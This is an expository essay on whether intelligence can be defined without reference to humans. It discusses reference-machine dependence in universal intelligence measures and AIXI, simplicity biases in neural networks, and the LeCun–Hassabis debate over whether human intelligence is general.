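Program length depends on the reference machine, so a pattern that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. The usual answer is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program. If that program is c bits long, switching to the new machine adds at most c bits to the complexity of anything and at most c errors to Solomonoff's bound.

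But the theorem puts no limit on c. For any finite set of data, there are machines for which the translation program is longer than the data, so the bound doesn't limit the number of errors on that data. For example, suppose a machine has a one-bit program for a million 1s followed by 0s forever, while all its other programs must begin with a hundred 0s. After a million 1s, a learner that uses this machine will confidently predict a 0. If the next bit is a 1, the learner drops the hypothesis after that one mistake, but a more elaborate machine could cause many more.

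Legg and Hutter admit that a change of machine can also change which of two agents is more intelligent. A small change is enough, as an example with two environments shows. In each environment, an agent presses one of two buttons each round. Switch rewards the agent for pressing a different button from the last one, and Repeat rewards it for pressing the same button again. The first chance to earn a reward is worth 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, so perfect play earns a total of 1. The agent loses the reward for any round it gets wrong.

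On machine A, the program "1" describes Switch and the program "01" describes Repeat. Every other working program consists of five 0s followed by a program for some ordinary machine. Switch therefore has a weight of 1/2, Repeat has 1/4, and all other environments together have at most 1/32. Machine B is the same except that "1" describes Repeat and "01" describes Switch. The ranges in the table allow for any reward an agent might get in the other environments. The two learners in the table find out from the first reward which environment they are in, and play perfectly from then on.

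| Agent | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Always changes button | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Always presses the same button | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Learner that starts by changing | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Learner that starts by repeating | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.66 |

On machine A, the agent that always changes button is about twice as intelligent as the one that never does, and on machine B it is about half as intelligent. The order of the two learners also reverses. Yet the complexity of any environment differs by at most one bit between the machines, so even the smallest difference that the invariance theorem could guarantee is enough to reverse the ranking.

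The example adapts a construction that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard presented at a conference in 2009. Hibbard proves in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that for any computable environment there is a machine that gives it a weight of 1/2 and gives all the others a combined weight as small as we like. An agent's score on that machine is almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment. If we choose chess, Deep Blue counts as more intelligent than any agent that plays chess noticeably worse, whatever else that agent can do.

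Hibbard also shows that equal weights are no way out. He considers environments with a finite number of states that never return to an earlier state, and gives the same weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, much as in the no-free-lunch theorems, so a useful measure has to favour some environments over others. Hibbard questions whether it should favour simple ones, however. Short programs make good answers, he says, but in this measure the programs are questions, and longer programs pose harder questions that arguably deserve more weight. (Complexity and difficulty can come apart, as Legg and Hutter had noted, since a very complex environment might pay the full reward whatever the agent does.)

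Hibbard suggests basing the reference machine on an ordinary programming language with operations for numbers. Numbers describe much of the physical world, so this would shift the weights towards environments that resemble it. He concludes that our definition of intelligence depends on intuitions we developed by using our minds in the physical world. This concedes part of the argument, since a domain now determines what counts as intelligent, but the domain he has in mind is the physical world, which octopuses also live in.

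### Machines on which AIXI fails

Jan Leike and Hutter found that a bad choice of reference machine harms agents more than predictors. In their simplest example, the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always 0. Given AIXI with a fixed reference machine, we can design the environment so that AIXI's first action leads to hell. If we then measure intelligence using a different reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with the other action scores close to 1.

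AIXI can also behave badly when its prior comes from a bad machine. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, meaning any rule for selecting actions, and build a "dogmatic prior" around it. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that acts like an ordinary one while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to hell, where it gets no reward, as soon as it deviates. Suppose this environment has a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior has a weight of 1/200. As long as AIXI obeys, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights. AIXI remains about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, so it expects less than 0.01 from disobeying. It will therefore obey whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying, and will never find out that disobeying doesn't lead to hell.

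The learner that expected a 0 after a million 1s saw the next bit whatever it guessed, so it discovered its mistake. An agent's observations, however, depend on its actions. Leike and Hutter note that even with a bad prior, AIXI comes to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what the actions it avoids would have brought. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. The prior's threat fails to deter AIXI only if AIXI considers nothing beyond the next reward.

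It follows that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which its universal intelligence is as close as we like to the highest possible score. If only a fixed number of steps count, there are also machines on which all agents tie. On these machines, every program begins with random bits that scramble the agent's actions, so no action is better than any other. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. By "subjective" they mean that the score depends on the choice of machine, and their proofs give humans no special role.

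Every policy is Pareto optimal when we consider all computable environments, as Leike and Hutter prove, so Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, which doesn't depend on the machine. To see why every policy has it, suppose a rival does better than some policy in one environment. At some point the two must choose different actions after the same history. Another environment can reproduce this history, then give full reward forever for the first policy's choice and nothing for the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well everywhere. This applies the second step of the argument to agents that act, without needing a uniform average. No agent can therefore rank above another just by doing at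 least as well everywhere, so any ranking has to weigh successes in some environments against failures in others.

More exploration would help an agent overcome a bad prior. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent devised by Tor Lattimore, whose rewards approach the best possible on average in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But to do this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to lose a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, where nothing it does makes any difference and so every action is as good as possible.

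### Would natural machines agree?

In 2007, Legg and Hutter already expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, which can deal with many environments. They also reported that natural choices of machine had little effect on how their simple agents ranked. On this view, a machine with a one-bit program for chess is an unnatural choice that nobody would make.

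The buttons example partly supports them. The agents with fixed habits gain or lose half their score when the machine changes, while the learners' scores change much less. If the rewards are spread evenly over 100 rounds, a learner loses only 1/100 by starting with the wrong button. On machine A, the two learners would then earn 0.7475 and 0.745 from Switch and Repeat, a difference too small to matter. So the defence works well where mistakes do little harm and agents have time to correct them. It doesn't work for environments like heaven and hell, where the first mistake is final. Some mistakes in real life can also be final, such as eating an unknown mushroom.

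It is also hard to say which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols that the machine may have. Another idea is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter calculate how long these translations are for their bad machines. When the threshold for disobedience is 0.01, as in the example above, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run the standard machine's programs with only seven extra bits. In the other direction, most of the bits are used to describe the standard machine and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. Even a strict limit on translation length might therefore allow a machine that makes AIXI useless. The choice of standard machine would also need to be justified.

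The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard. He proposed letting universal machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely. How often each machine came up in the long run would be its natural weight. But he found that the process has no stable distribution, so it can't supply the weights. Some other method might still single out a privileged notion of simplicity, but nobody had found such a method when Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015, and they saw no prospect of one.

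A second defence is that a preference for short programs, on any ordinary machine, is a far weaker bias than a human's. This seems right for prediction. If a translation program between two programming languages is 10,000 bits long, switching languages raises the bound on errors by at most 10,000, which is 1% of a million observations. Solomonoff's prior doesn't rule out any computable pattern, and nobody could guarantee the same of a human being.

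The defence is much weaker for the measure of intelligence. A predictor's prior loses influence as data come in, but the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula never change. If translating between two machines takes a 10,000-bit program, the weights they give the same environment can differ by a factor of up to 2^10,000. Ordinary programming languages may well agree far more closely about the simplest environments, which matter most to the score, but the invariance theorem doesn't show this.

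The third step of the argument still applies to Legg and Hutter's definition, because the definition's weights amount to a choice of domain. But the definition counts against the fourth step, because nothing in the formula makes that domain human. A person has to choose the reference machine, but people also choose units of length, and that doesn't make length a fact about people. The comparison is imperfect, because changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, while changing from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer.

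### Weakness instead of brevity

All these difficulties come from measuring simplicity by length, so one might try a different measure. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that of the hypotheses that fit what it has seen, a learner should choose the one that claims the least. Length is a poor guide to how much a hypothesis claims. As he points out, "all things are blue crabs" is short but claims a great deal, while a complicated statement may claim almost nothing. His version of Occam's razor is "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

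Bennett starts with a vocabulary, a finite set of basic statements that are each true or false of any state of the world. A hypothesis is a combination of basic statements. Its weakness is the number of statements in the language that contain all of its basic statements, alone or with others. He proves that if all tasks in the language are equally likely, the weakest hypothesis that fits the known cases has the best chance of being right about new ones. To prove this, he counts the possible extensions of the task that each hypothesis suits. A hypothesis that allows five decisions beyond the known cases suits 2⁵ = 32 extensions, while one that allows three suits only 2³ = 8.

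Bennett also tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem had four bits of input and four bits of output, so there were 16 correct lines. A program was given some of these lines and found both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. It then used each hypothesis to fill in a missing bit in each of the 16 lines. The table shows the share of trials in which a hypothesis got every line right.

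| Operation | Lines seen | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

With six lines of addition the difference is well within the margin of error, but with fourteen the weakest hypothesis succeeds almost three times as often. Addition wasn't a random choice from all possible tasks, so these results are evidence beyond the proof. They don't test Solomonoff's prior, though, because Bennett measures the length of a hypothesis by counting its basic statements, while Solomonoff's method considers programs of every kind and combines the predictions of all those that fit.

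Bennett designed his formalism partly to answer the charge that AIXI's performance is subjective. But weakness depends on the vocabulary, much as program length depends on the reference machine. Suppose that "it is a bird" and "it is a fish" both explain what a learner has seen. If the vocabulary has names for ten kinds of birds and two kinds of fish, and no other way to add detail, then "bird" has a weakness of 11 (itself and ten more detailed statements) and "fish" has a weakness of 3. The learner should therefore choose "bird". If the numbers of kinds are reversed, it should choose "fish", although neither the animal nor the evidence has changed. The proof also depends on the vocabulary, which determines which tasks exist and therefore what it means for them all to be equally likely.

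So the proposal moves the dependence from the reference machine to the vocabulary. Bennett accepts that the choice of vocabulary matters. He attributes part of the success of the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program that finds rules behind sequences, to a language that its designers had tailored to such sequences. The program can do well only on tasks that this language can express. He suggests that the architecture of a neural network determines its vocabulary.

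## Neural networks and the preference for simple patterns

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, but we can build and test neural networks. A network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Networks of similar design now work with text, photographs and tables of numbers. If a single broad bias explains their success on most problems that actually arise, we could define intelligence in terms of that bias without mentioning humans. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that there is such a bias, a preference for data with low Kolmogorov complexity.

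### Most data sets are simple

Goldblum and colleagues start with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose a fair die with C faces settles the label of each of n examples. A classifier that predicted these labels well would let us store them in less space, because we could record its program and then only the corrections to its guesses. But hardly any random list of labels fits into much less space than the list itself. So it is very likely that every classifier leaves us needing, for each label, at least

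log₂ C − (length of the classifier's program in bits) / n

bits, apart from some small terms. With two labels, a classifier that guesses blindly leaves us needing one bit per label. If there are a million examples and the program is 10,000 bits long, the figure is still about 0.99, which means that the classifier gets at most about 56% of the labels right. A program of a million bits could contain the whole list, but it would be no help with the next label.

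Ordinary data aren't like this. When Goldblum and colleagues ran a standard compression program on a collection of Amazon reviews, the result took up 393 megabytes. When they randomly shuffled the data first, it took up 837 megabytes. For a collection of recorded speech, the difference was proportionally smaller, 8.36 gigabytes against 9.69, but still far too large to be chance.

### An image network that reads tables

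Engineers designed convolutional networks for photographs. These networks detect the same small patterns all over an image, a design that assumes neighbouring pixels belong together. Goldblum and colleagues gave them tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a picture with one pixel for each feature, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. They also gave every label the same number of examples, so a network couldn't score well by always predicting the most common one. A small nine-layer network still learned to label rows it hadn't seen.

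They explain this by a bound on the error. If a trained network compresses to K bits, its error on new cases will probably exceed its error on n training examples by at most about

√(K ln 2 / 2n)

For a network of 8,000 bits and a million examples, that is about five percentage points. The bound came close to the error that Goldblum and colleagues measured. The formula contains nothing about pictures or aeroplanes, so they conclude that a preference for simple solutions accounts for almost all of the network's success.

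This is good evidence that simple solutions to these problems exist and that a network built for images can find them. It is weaker evidence about what networks learn without added constraints, because Goldblum and colleagues restricted training to between 250 and 2,000 adjustable numbers to make the networks compress well. Some of the simplicity came from that restriction. The networks did much better than chance, but they may not have done as well as a method designed for tables.

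They also tested whether a single learner can do well on both small and large sets of examples. GoogLeNet, a small image network, got 93.8% right on CIFAR-10, a small collection of pictures, but only 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet. ViT, a large network, got 72.0% and 81.1%. A weighted mixture of the two, with a penalty for relying on the large one, got 93.9% and 81.1%. On CIFAR-100, another small collection, the mixture got 72.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 75.2%. So one learner can replace two with little loss of accuracy, at least when all the problems involve photographs.

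### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues tested the language model GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i counts up from zero. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, roughly as it does under Solomonoff's prior. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

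GPT-3 was trained on vast amounts of human writing, so its preference might have come from that text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore generated sequences of 100 binary symbols from versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, some trained and some with random weights. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the whole sequence when repeated, so a row of identical symbols scores 1 and a sequence without repetition scores 100. Sequences of coin tosses score 98.36 on average.

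| Model | Average complexity before training | Average complexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The gap of 0.36 between the untrained models and the coin tosses is small, but with 100,000 sequences from each source, chance can't explain it. It would be the same if about one sequence in 270 repeated a single symbol and all the others were coin tosses. Untrained models do prefer simple sequences, and the preference was easy to see in a separate test with sequences of ten symbols. This measure may hide some of it, since one wrong symbol in the middle of a perfect repetition raises the score sharply. Still, training added more than a hundred times as much on this measure, and people wrote the training text.

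### How strong the preference has to be

Networks might both prefer simple patterns and learn well without the preference causing the learning. Testing this requires changing the preference while leaving the rest of the network alone. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this with a type of network whose preference for simplicity weakens as its random starting weights get larger.

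Mingard and colleagues tested neural networks on rules that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. They trained each network on the correct labels of 64 strings until it made no mistakes, then had it predict the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fitted the training labels. When the correct rule was simple, networks with a strong preference for simple rules predicted the remaining labels much better than networks with a weak one. When the rule was very complex, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among all the rules that fitted did no better than chance.

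Even the weak preference made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. It still failed, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of rules. Suppose a learner halves a rule's weight for each extra bit. The 2²⁰ rules of complexity 20 then have the same total weight as the 2¹⁰⁰ rules of complexity 100. If the learner instead halves the weight once for every two extra bits, the complex group gets about a trillion times the weight of the simple one, and the learner will almost certainly pick a complex rule that fits the examples by accident. Mingard and colleagues found that their strongly biased network was close to the first case, where the preference just cancels the growth in the number of rules.

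Mingard and colleagues measured these preferences without any training, by giving networks random weights a hundred million times and recording which rules they produced. From these frequencies they could predict fairly accurately what trained networks would learn, so in this setting most of the bias is present before training. The experiment is strong evidence that the preference causes the success, but only for simple targets. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ rules, the three learners perform equally well, as Wolpert's theorem implies. Mingard and colleagues also address why large networks generalise at all, but not why one good network does better than another. A ranking of systems by intelligence would need an answer to the second question.

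### Networks without the preference

Some networks have no such preference. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and applies a fixed rule, the activation function. The most popular one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks of many designs random weights and drew the output of each as a grey picture. With ReLU, the pictures were smooth regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. With sine waves as the activation function, they became more intricate as layers were added or weights increased. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards low or high frequencies (gradual or rapid changes in the output). They could train it like any other, but it was practically useless.

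Teney and colleagues then looked for problems where a preference for simplicity hurts learning. In one, the input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the label flips as the sum rises. ReLU networks learned the rule only when the divisor was 10. For 7 and 4, they could fit all the training examples and still fail on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned them to favour more complex outputs. Other networks failed even with tuning, so the right level of complexity isn't enough.

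"Add the numbers, divide by 4 and look at the remainder" is a very short program, so the rule has low Kolmogorov complexity. Using 10 instead of 4 hardly changes the program's length. The three rules are about equally simple by Solomonoff's standard, yet a ReLU network learns only one of them. The network favours outputs that change gradually. These often have short programs, but so do some outputs that change abruptly. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers also can't carry out many short programs that would generalise well, because they do a fixed amount of computing for each input.

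In another experiment, Teney and colleagues showed networks handwritten digits beside a coloured band. During training, the correct answer rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour, so either was enough to predict it. Networks that favoured simple functions relied on the colour. Those tuned to an intermediate level of complexity read the digit best, and those tuned to higher levels did worse. Nothing in the training examples favours the digit over the colour, although researchers call the digit the real target and the colour a shortcut. At least here, which bias counts as good depends on what somebody wants to know. A post office would want the digit, while an ink manufacturer might want the colour.

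Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a program to search for the best activation function for each task. For image classification, it found functions almost identical to ReLU and to a close relative of it. For several other tasks, it found functions that did better than ReLU by favouring more complex solutions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have puzzled engineers for decades, since a trivial solution is unlikely to exist. On this view, the right bias depends partly on how a problem came to our attention.

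### A bias relative to what one already knows

Goldblum and colleagues infer from the success of neural networks that it is right to prefer low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why", and they think no record of past success can answer that.

They explain this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature has an inborn rule for answering any number from 0 to 18 with a number in the same range. Every day a number comes up, and only the creatures that answer with that same number survive. If 4, 8 and 11 come up on the first three days, all the survivors have answered those three correctly. But if every possible rule was equally common at the start, the survivors' answers to every other number are still evenly spread, so only one in 19 will survive a new number on the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. Selection can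 strengthen a useful bias that some creatures already have, but it can't create one when all rules start out equally common.

Ebtekar and colleagues think the first living things weren't uniform in this way. In their view, molecules that rearrange themselves at random form simple circuits more often than complicated ones, so early life was more likely to follow rules that simple circuits can compute. If this is correct, it gives a reason, independent of any data set, to expect simple patterns to be useful. But it is a conjecture about chemistry, and any general measure of simplicity would still depend on a reference machine.

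Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with accessibility. A thing is accessible to a learner if short instructions are enough to obtain it from the information the learner already has. *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command. They call everything a learner can draw on its "information vantage point". Their ideal learner uses Solomonoff's method, except that its programs may look things up in that information, so a program that fetches a useful tool can be very short.

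They compare this learner with a rival by giving each a penalty based on the probability it assigned to what actually happened: one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, three for 1/8. They prove that the rival's total can be lower than the learner's by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's program already contains and the learner lacks, plus a constant. A rival whose total is 1,000 bits lower must therefore have started with nearly 1,000 bits of such information. They also prove that no short program can reliably create this information, even with random numbers. The learner is not guaranteed to predict well, but no method available to it will do much better.

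This is a better answer to the problem of the reference machine than calling some machines natural. If a learner knows of a more suitable machine, its information includes that machine, and a short program can use it. The constant still depends on the underlying machine, although Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose a machine that keeps the constant small. The theorem assumes unlimited computing time and covers prediction but not action, where a bad prior does the most damage.

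Under the theorem, the best bias depends on what a learner starts from. A language model starts from what people have written and an octopus from what its ancestors passed on, so no single bias is best for both. This fits the third step of the argument about intelligence. But the theorem would be the same if humans had never existed, which counts against the fourth step.

It is uncertain whether real networks come near this ideal, and Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They cite a finding that a disproportionate share of wide networks with random weights compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They leave open whether this extends to a preference for short programs in general, and the remainder problem suggests that it doesn't for ReLU networks.

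### Who chose the data

The data in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments include product reviews, readings from books, photographs, airline delays and clicks on advertisements. People produced these data, or recorded them because somebody wanted to predict something. They chose what to measure, which columns to include and what to use as the label. They were probably also more likely to keep a data set if some method could learn from it. Goldblum and colleagues write of "the real-world learning problems we care about" and say they can't be sure that their findings hold for all data sets.

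People also chose the networks, and Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU and similar components became popular because researchers were looking for designs that worked well on real data. If many of those researchers tested their designs on photographs, it isn't surprising that ReLU is almost ideal for photographs.

This makes it hard to tell how many predictable problems the networks' bias suits. Suppose they could learn either 90% or 5% of all the predictable problems in the world. If people collect only problems that networks can learn, the networks will succeed on the whole collection in both cases, so we can't tell from their success which figure is right. Real selection is less strict, so the success is some evidence for the higher figure, but nobody can say how strong that evidence is without knowing which problems people left out.

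Selection can't explain everything, because people who pick out data with patterns don't create the patterns. Some of the patterns in airline delays, for example, come from the weather. One design works on very different subjects, which is good evidence against the view that every domain needs its own kind of learner. But the subjects might still have something in common because humans took an interest in all of them.

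The fourth step is a claim about what speakers mean by "intelligent", so an experiment on networks couldn't settle it alone, but it could show whether the claim matters. If a bias that suits human problems suits most other learnable problems equally well, we can leave humans out of the definition and still rank systems in much the same order. If it doesn't, we have to specify in the definition whose problems count.

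Finding out would require problems that nobody had picked for being interesting. Researchers could place sensors at random, record their readings, and draw lots to decide which reading to predict from which others. They could add problems that matter to other species, such as locating prey from distortions in an electric field, as some fish do. They would have to fix the network's design beforehand and report every failure. Many of these problems would be hopeless for any learner, so a failure should count against the network only if a learner with a different bias succeeded, as happened with the remainders.

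Existing data are only partly free of human choices. Ebtekar and colleagues describe work by Jordi Grau-Moya and others, who trained a network entirely on the output of random programs. This avoids human subject matter, but somebody had to choose the programming language, so the data still depend on a choice of reference machine. Data on planetary orbits have nothing to do with human affairs, but astronomers selected them, partly because they were so regular. Randomly placed sensors would be better than either, but they would still register only what people have built sensors to detect.

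## Whether human intelligence is general: a dispute and two experiments

If humans could learn to solve almost any problem that has a pattern, a definition of intelligence based on human problems would leave little out. In December 2025, two AI researchers disagreed in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

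Universal intelligence here means competence across all possible problems, while general intelligence means the capacity to become competent in many real-world domains. A person's intelligence could be very general without being close to universal. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argues that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He adds that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory.

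They also drew opposite lessons from chess. LeCun said that humans "suck" at it because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Hassabis found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Both can be right, since LeCun was talking about how well people do one task and Hassabis about how many new things they can learn.

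### Counting what a brain could compute

LeCun had given a more mathematical argument in an earlier interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, the signal from one eye at any moment is a string of a million bits. To recognise cats, the brain has to sort these strings into those that show a cat and those that don't. A rule that gives a yes or no for every string is a Boolean function. LeCun says the visual cortex could compute only a tiny fraction of all possible Boolean functions, and concludes that "we are ridiculously specialized".

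Ten fibres could carry 2^10 = 1,024 signals, so there would be 2^1,024, or about 10^308, functions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A million fibres could carry 2^1,000,000 signals, a number with 301,030 digits, so there would be 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. If a brain has 10^15 connections and each can have any of a thousand strengths, the brain has about 2^(10^16) possible states. It can therefore compute at most that many functions, which is practically zero as a share of the total for a million fibres.

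However, the calculation would give the same result for any other physical system. If every atom in the observable universe could store a trillion bits, a computer made of all of them would have about 2^(10^92) states, and its share of the functions would still be practically zero. So the argument proves that nothing in the universe is universal in this sense, which Hassabis doesn't dispute. It can't show that humans are more specialised than an octopus, or than a machine somebody might build.

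Nearly all the functions in LeCun's count also have no pattern, so no learner could get them right from examples except by luck, and it seems odd to call failing to learn them a blind spot.

The count doesn't refute what Hassabis said about learning in theory either. With ten fibres, a person could compute any of the 10^308 functions by writing the correct answer for each of the 1,024 signals in a notebook and looking it up. With a million fibres, no notebook would be large enough, but Hassabis assumes enough memory.

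Hassabis's own claim has a different weakness. A laptop with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. It can run any program, but someone has to find the right program first. Putnam's construction shows that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern from observation, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis's claim holds only if the data can include instructions on what to compute.

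LeCun has a better argument in the same interview. He imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently scrambles the order of the fibres. The brain would still get all the same information, and the scrambled signal would have as much structure as the normal one. But LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and points close together in the world would now arrive far apart. This is a thought experiment, but the bias it describes is real. An artificial network in which every input connects to every unit would learn scrambled pictures as easily as ordinary ones, though it would usually need many more examples of ordinary pictures than a network with local connections.

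The example shows that the visual cortex is specialised, but a person can do more than the visual cortex can. An engineer whose camera had scrambled wires could write a program to restore the picture. Nearby points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the program could work out which wires carry neighbouring points. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* similarly argues, in reply to LeCun, that people get beyond their inborn abilities by handing over parts of their thinking to proofs, symbols and tools. It adds that LeCun's denial that human intelligence is general holds only if "general" means covering all possible problems.

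LeCun also suggests that people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't imagine the problems they are missing. In his example, we measure a gas's temperature and pressure and treat the rest of its molecules' motion as heat, but that motion might have a strong structure that we aren't "wired to perceive". This is possible, and collections of data that people have chosen raise the same difficulty. But people have discovered many things they can't perceive, such as radio waves, so the limits of our senses don't always limit what we can learn.

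### Adaptability instead of generality

In February 2026, LeCun answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They say they haven't confused the two kinds of intelligence, because they deny that humans have either. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle very few of the possible problems. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who they say is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. But humans write such programs, which fits Hassabis's point better than theirs.

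They also argue that a system with a finite amount of energy can't learn infinitely many tasks, because each task would get almost none of it. This would be right if learning one task never helped with another, but a child who learns to read can use that skill to study law, medicine or cookery. LeCun and his co-authors accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that it can also make performance worse. They expect a system built only to fold proteins to fold them better than one that also has to fold laundry.

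They propose a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of artificial general intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

This brings LeCun close to his opponents. At a summit in India that month, he repeated that humans are "extremely specialised" and called adaptability "the hallmark of true intelligence", according to the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* defines general intelligence as the ability to become competent in new domains through learning and abstraction, which is much the same as adaptability. So the dispute is partly about whether the word "general" fits an ability that both sides value.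 They also disagree about how far human adaptability extends, which experiments can test.

Ranking systems by how fast they learn requires choosing the tasks first, because one system might learn chemistry quickly and music slowly while another does the opposite. LeCun and his co-authors limit the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless ones. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions of utility, but leave the choice to others because they think it hardly affects their argument. But the definition affects which of two systems ranks higher. If utility means usefulness to people, the proposal clearly illustrates the fourth step of the argument, because human concerns still determine which tasks count, even if the system exceeds human abilities.

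### Intelligence compared with strength

Scott Alexander defends the everyday use of the word "intelligence" in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares intelligence with strength. When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and so on. These abilities tend to go together, so one word can cover them. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might be better at boxing and the other at lifting. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but perhaps neither more nor less intelligent than Beethoven.

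Alexander argues that mental abilities correlate about as strongly as physical ones. The correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, is 0.72, while the correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands is 0.76. If the SAT scores follow bell curves, then in about three out of four random pairs of students, the one with the higher mathematical score also has the higher verbal score.

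This is a good reply to the counting argument. No one can perform more than a tiny share of all conceivable physical feats, but we don't conclude that strength is an illusion. A correlation, however, depends on which tests we use and who takes them. Both parts of the SAT measure things people learn at school. Alexander adds that humans do better on both parts than chimpanzees, cows and fish, but that is weak evidence, because no other animal can take the test.

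Alexander's argument about causes is stronger. Arm strength and leg strength go together partly because health and hormones affect all muscles. He thinks that the number of neurons, the connections between brain regions and the time available for learning affect many mental abilities in the same way, across species as well as among people. He makes an exception for special instincts, such as those that birds use to navigate. If he is right, the various abilities have common causes that can be described without mentioning humans. To test this, researchers would have to compare species on tasks chosen without humans in mind.

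### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the choice of tasks part of the definition. An agent's generality is

G(A) = average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

Here A is the agent and τ is a task. The distribution μ determines how often each task comes up, so it serves as the domain. Π is the agent's performance, which we can scale from 0 to 1, and B is a budget that limits computing, memory, examples, time and tool use. Majumdar holds that calling a system general without specifying all of these is meaningless, rather than false.

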